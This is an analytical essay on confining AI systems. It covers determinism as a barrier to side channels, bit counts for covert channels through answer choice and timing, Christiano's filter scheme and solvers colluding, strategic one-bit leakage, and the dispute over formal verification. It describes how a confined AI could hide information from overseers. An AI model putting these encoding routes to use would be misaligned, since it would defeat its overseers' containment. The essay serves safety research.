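David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, argued in *Side-channels* (2022) that it is much easier to stop information from getting into a computation than from getting out of it. An attacker outside a computer can use an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or any other instrument, whereas a program inside can use only what the computer provides.

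Let run(p, x, w) be the full sequence of values that a program p computes from an input x in a world w. If the program is deterministic and the computer executes it correctly, then

run(p, x, w) = run(p, x, w′) for any two worlds w and w′.

Nothing in the run reveals which of these worlds the program is in. This is noninterference with the usual roles reversed, since the outside world is the secret and the program is the observer.

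Dalrymple recommended two precautions:

- The inputs should be just as likely in an imagined universe with different physics and different intelligent creatures. Games of Go that a system plays against itself meet this condition. A simulator of randomly shaped objects obeying Newton's laws reveals a little more, but it is useful for more kinds of engineering.
- The program should have no access to a clock, a network or random numbers, and the computer should have error-correcting memory.

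He thought AI developers took neither precaution by default, and that either would help. The argument covers only what the program can learn. The program's answer still affects the people who use it, and observers can measure how long the program ran.

One reader objected that no computer is perfectly deterministic, because cosmic rays, for instance, can flip bits in memory. Dalrymple replied with an estimate. Memory in large computing clusters has between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and training the language model GPT-3 took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults in the whole training run is therefore between

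0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 1 × 10⁶ = 0.0002 and 20 × 10⁻⁹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 0.06.

Even at the upper end, about 94% of such runs would have no memory fault, assuming faults are independent. A run with 100 times as many device-hours would have between 0.02 and 6 faults on average, so the estimate is less reassuring for larger systems. But Dalrymple also argued that a few random faults would reveal almost nothing about a subject such as virology, and that argument doesn't depend on the size of the run. The estimate doesn't include other problems the reader mentioned, such as processor bugs and errors caused by heat.

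Another objection was that a program can learn something about its hardware from rounding in its own arithmetic. A computer that splits a long sum among eight cores can get a slightly different result from one that adds the numbers in order. Dalrymple answered that computers anywhere would probably use a similar binary number format, and that designers should filter out details that vary between manufacturers. Rounding reveals facts about the computer, not about people or viruses, but those facts could still help a solver looking for a weakness in the computer, which was the reader's concern.

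Spectre let JavaScript programs read data from outside their sandbox, so it seems to be a counterexample to the argument. Dalrymple replied that such attacks need a source of nondeterminism, like the second thread that served as a clock in the attack on Chrome. A reader answered that any source of nondeterminism the designers had overlooked might be used as a clock, but didn't claim to have one that worked. Dalrymple's best evidence was blockchains, on which many computers have to get the same result from the same program. People could profit from breaking that agreement, so blockchains are a demanding test, though their programs are tiny compared with an AI training run.

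Training also spreads work over many processors, which may finish in an unpredictable order. Forcing a fixed order makes some processors wait. Dalrymple wrote that large training runs had already given up nondeterminism for other reasons, and that making them fully deterministic would have no noticeable downside. He gave no measurements for this claim.

One reader called the argument circular because preventing all nondeterminism prevents such leaks by definition. The argument is valid, but it applies to a physical computer only if the hardware meets its assumptions, as is also true of seL4's confidentiality theorem.

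For current AI systems, the input condition is the larger problem. The agents in Philipp's project were mostly Claude Opus 5.5, a language model trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Giving such a model only formal tasks doesn't remove what it has already learned about people. Dalrymple's argument therefore supports building special-purpose solvers from carefully chosen data, but offers little assurance about a general model restricted to mathematics.

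### Counting the choices that a checker leaves open

If a checker would accept any of N answers, a solver's choice among them can carry up to log₂ N bits. If an observer can distinguish D different delays before the answer arrives, the delay can carry another log₂ D bits.

| What the solver can choose | Possibilities | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,024 acceptable answers | 1,024 | 10 |
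| One of 8 distinguishable delays | 8 | 3 |
| Both | 8,192 | 13 |
| Whether to give the only acceptable answer at a fixed time | 2 | 1 |

Over 1,000 questions, 13 bits per answer add up to 13,000 bits, or about 1.6 kilobytes.

A task can remove the solver's choice among answers by requiring a canonical one, such as the shortest acceptable answer, with ties broken by dictionary order. Releasing every answer at a fixed time removes the solver's choice of delay. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) points out that even when the answer is provably unique, the solver can decline to give it, and so still controls at most one bit.

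*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) proposed a way to find a canonical answer through yes-or-no questions. The solver gives its answers only to a filter, which reports whether it received an acceptable one, always after exactly ten minutes. Suppose the acceptable answers are 011, 100 and 110. The user asks for one that begins with 0, and the filter reports success. The user then tries longer beginnings, and the filter reports failure for 00, success for 01, failure for 010 and success for 011. The user has found the first acceptable answer in dictionary order without letting the solver choose.

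This takes about two questions per bit. Christiano wrote that a more sophisticated version could find a proof of length one trillion with about 80 questions. But the filter can verify only successes, so if the solver pretended it couldn't find an answer beginning with 0, the user would end up with 100. Christiano planned to prevent this with rewards and punishments. After readers argued that the solvers might cooperate with each other, he added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

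A proof that no acceptable answer comes earlier would solve this particular problem. Philipp's checkers already verify similar claims, such as that no solution exists or that none is better, for some classes of problem. But such a proof can be very long and much harder to find than the answer itself. The largest in Philipp's speed tests took up 4.6 gigabytes. The proof would also have to stay inside the checker, because there are usually many ways to write one, and the solver could send information through its choice among them.

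A fixed release time also has drawbacks. Answers to easy problems are held until the deadline, and problems that take longer get no answer. If finding a unique answer takes too much computation, Ammann suggests limiting, rather than eliminating, the information that the choice of answer can carry.

Requiring a canonical answer prevents the solver from choosing among valid answers, but it doesn't control quantities the specification omits. The first ISA-compliant processor design in dictionary order could still be one whose division time reveals the whole divisor. Christiano similarly warned that a typical solution to some problems might be harmful even if nobody had selected it to cause harm.

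A specification can restrict a quantity such as timing without fixing its value. For example, Lau and colleagues require a circuit's timing to depend only on public information. The designer can still choose how the timing depends on that information, so an AI system designing the circuit could in principle use that choice to encode something it knows.

### Why capacity doesn't determine harm

These bit counts are upper limits. To communicate, a solver needs information worth sending, a reason to send it, and a recipient who notices the message and knows how to interpret it. A compiler chooses among an enormous number of equivalent programs, but it follows fixed rules, so an observer can learn nothing from its choices that they couldn't learn from the source code and the compiler.

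A small capacity doesn't guarantee little harm, though. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, considers a version of Lampson's problem in which the service and its owner can both reason about what to communicate. If they share enough knowledge, they may each work out, without discussing it, which fact about the customer would be most damaging. The service then needs to send only that fact, such as whether the customer has a particular diagnosis, and one bit may be enough.

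According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage therefore supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender doesn't choose what to leak strategically.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the average amount of information in it.

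The last condition can be very strict. A yes-or-no fact has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, but a diagnosis that applies to 1 in 100 people has only about 0.08 bits. Even a solver that can only answer or decline exceeds that limit.

Schroeder de Witt makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. How far a solver could use side channels also depends on what it knows. A solver that had seen only Dalrymple's carefully chosen inputs would have no confidential data about anyone and little knowledge in common with a receiver. A language model working on a company's private code could have both.

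### The dispute over machine-checked guarantees for AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the strongest claims for formal methods in AI safety. In a 2023 paper, they called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", and they hoped for proofs about physical systems such as drones and DNA synthesizers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system's outputs meet the specification in that model.

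Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered errors in the program, but not a short circuit in the computer or the success of the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. He adds that a user can't easily confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

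In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) took the more moderate view that formal verification is useful but many papers claim too much for it.

In reply, Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be incomplete as long as its predictions are true. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the model allows for more possibilities than can occur, the verifier will reject some safe actions but won't approve a dangerous one. A monitor can also compare the system's behavior with the model's predictions and switch the system to a safer mode if they differ.

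This is a good answer to uncertainty about quantities that the model includes. It is less convincing for side channels, because the model often omits the quantity altogether, as with the clock frequency in Hertzbleed, and a monitor can't detect a change in something it doesn't measure. For a related reason, Ammann limits the approach to AI systems that are too dangerous to interact with directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles from inside a computer. She describes it as one of several safety methods, unsuitable for chatbots and better suited to problems such as managing power grids.

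One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what share of economically valuable work would allow proofs that an answer is correct and unique. If the share is small, developers will want to use AI for many tasks that the guarantees don't cover.

Some of the 2026 work makes narrower claims. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a small program through which an AI system carries out actions. Their proof lets the AI request any action on a fixed list, in any order, and shows that PocketFlow still produces only effects that a written policy allows. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the AI's training or motives.

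However, the policy doesn't keep the AI's choices secret. If it allows four actions at every step, a sequence of 20 actions can carry up to 40 bits of information. Moon and Varshney also assume that every effect the AI has on the outside world goes through the program they verified. They leave the operating system and hardware to other protections. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) similarly excludes side channels through timing, power and network metadata from its guarantees.

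Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behavior has fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. The cases people need may still be solvable, since solvers regularly handle large NP-complete problems. Philipp's checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers that the project relied on to verify its own checkers and example programs.

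*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It says that verification can't eliminate all risks but can secure many vulnerable components, and that AI coding agents could make it affordable on a much larger scale.

As proofs become easier to produce, the specifications matter more. Philipp points out that a checker could copy its input to an extra output channel and still satisfy its correctness theorem, because the theorem guarantees only that the checker accepts no false proof. The project didn't build such a checker, but none of its automatic tests covered side channels. Philipp concludes that only a review of the specification can fix this problem, for instance by requiring an argument about side channels along with the proof of correctness.
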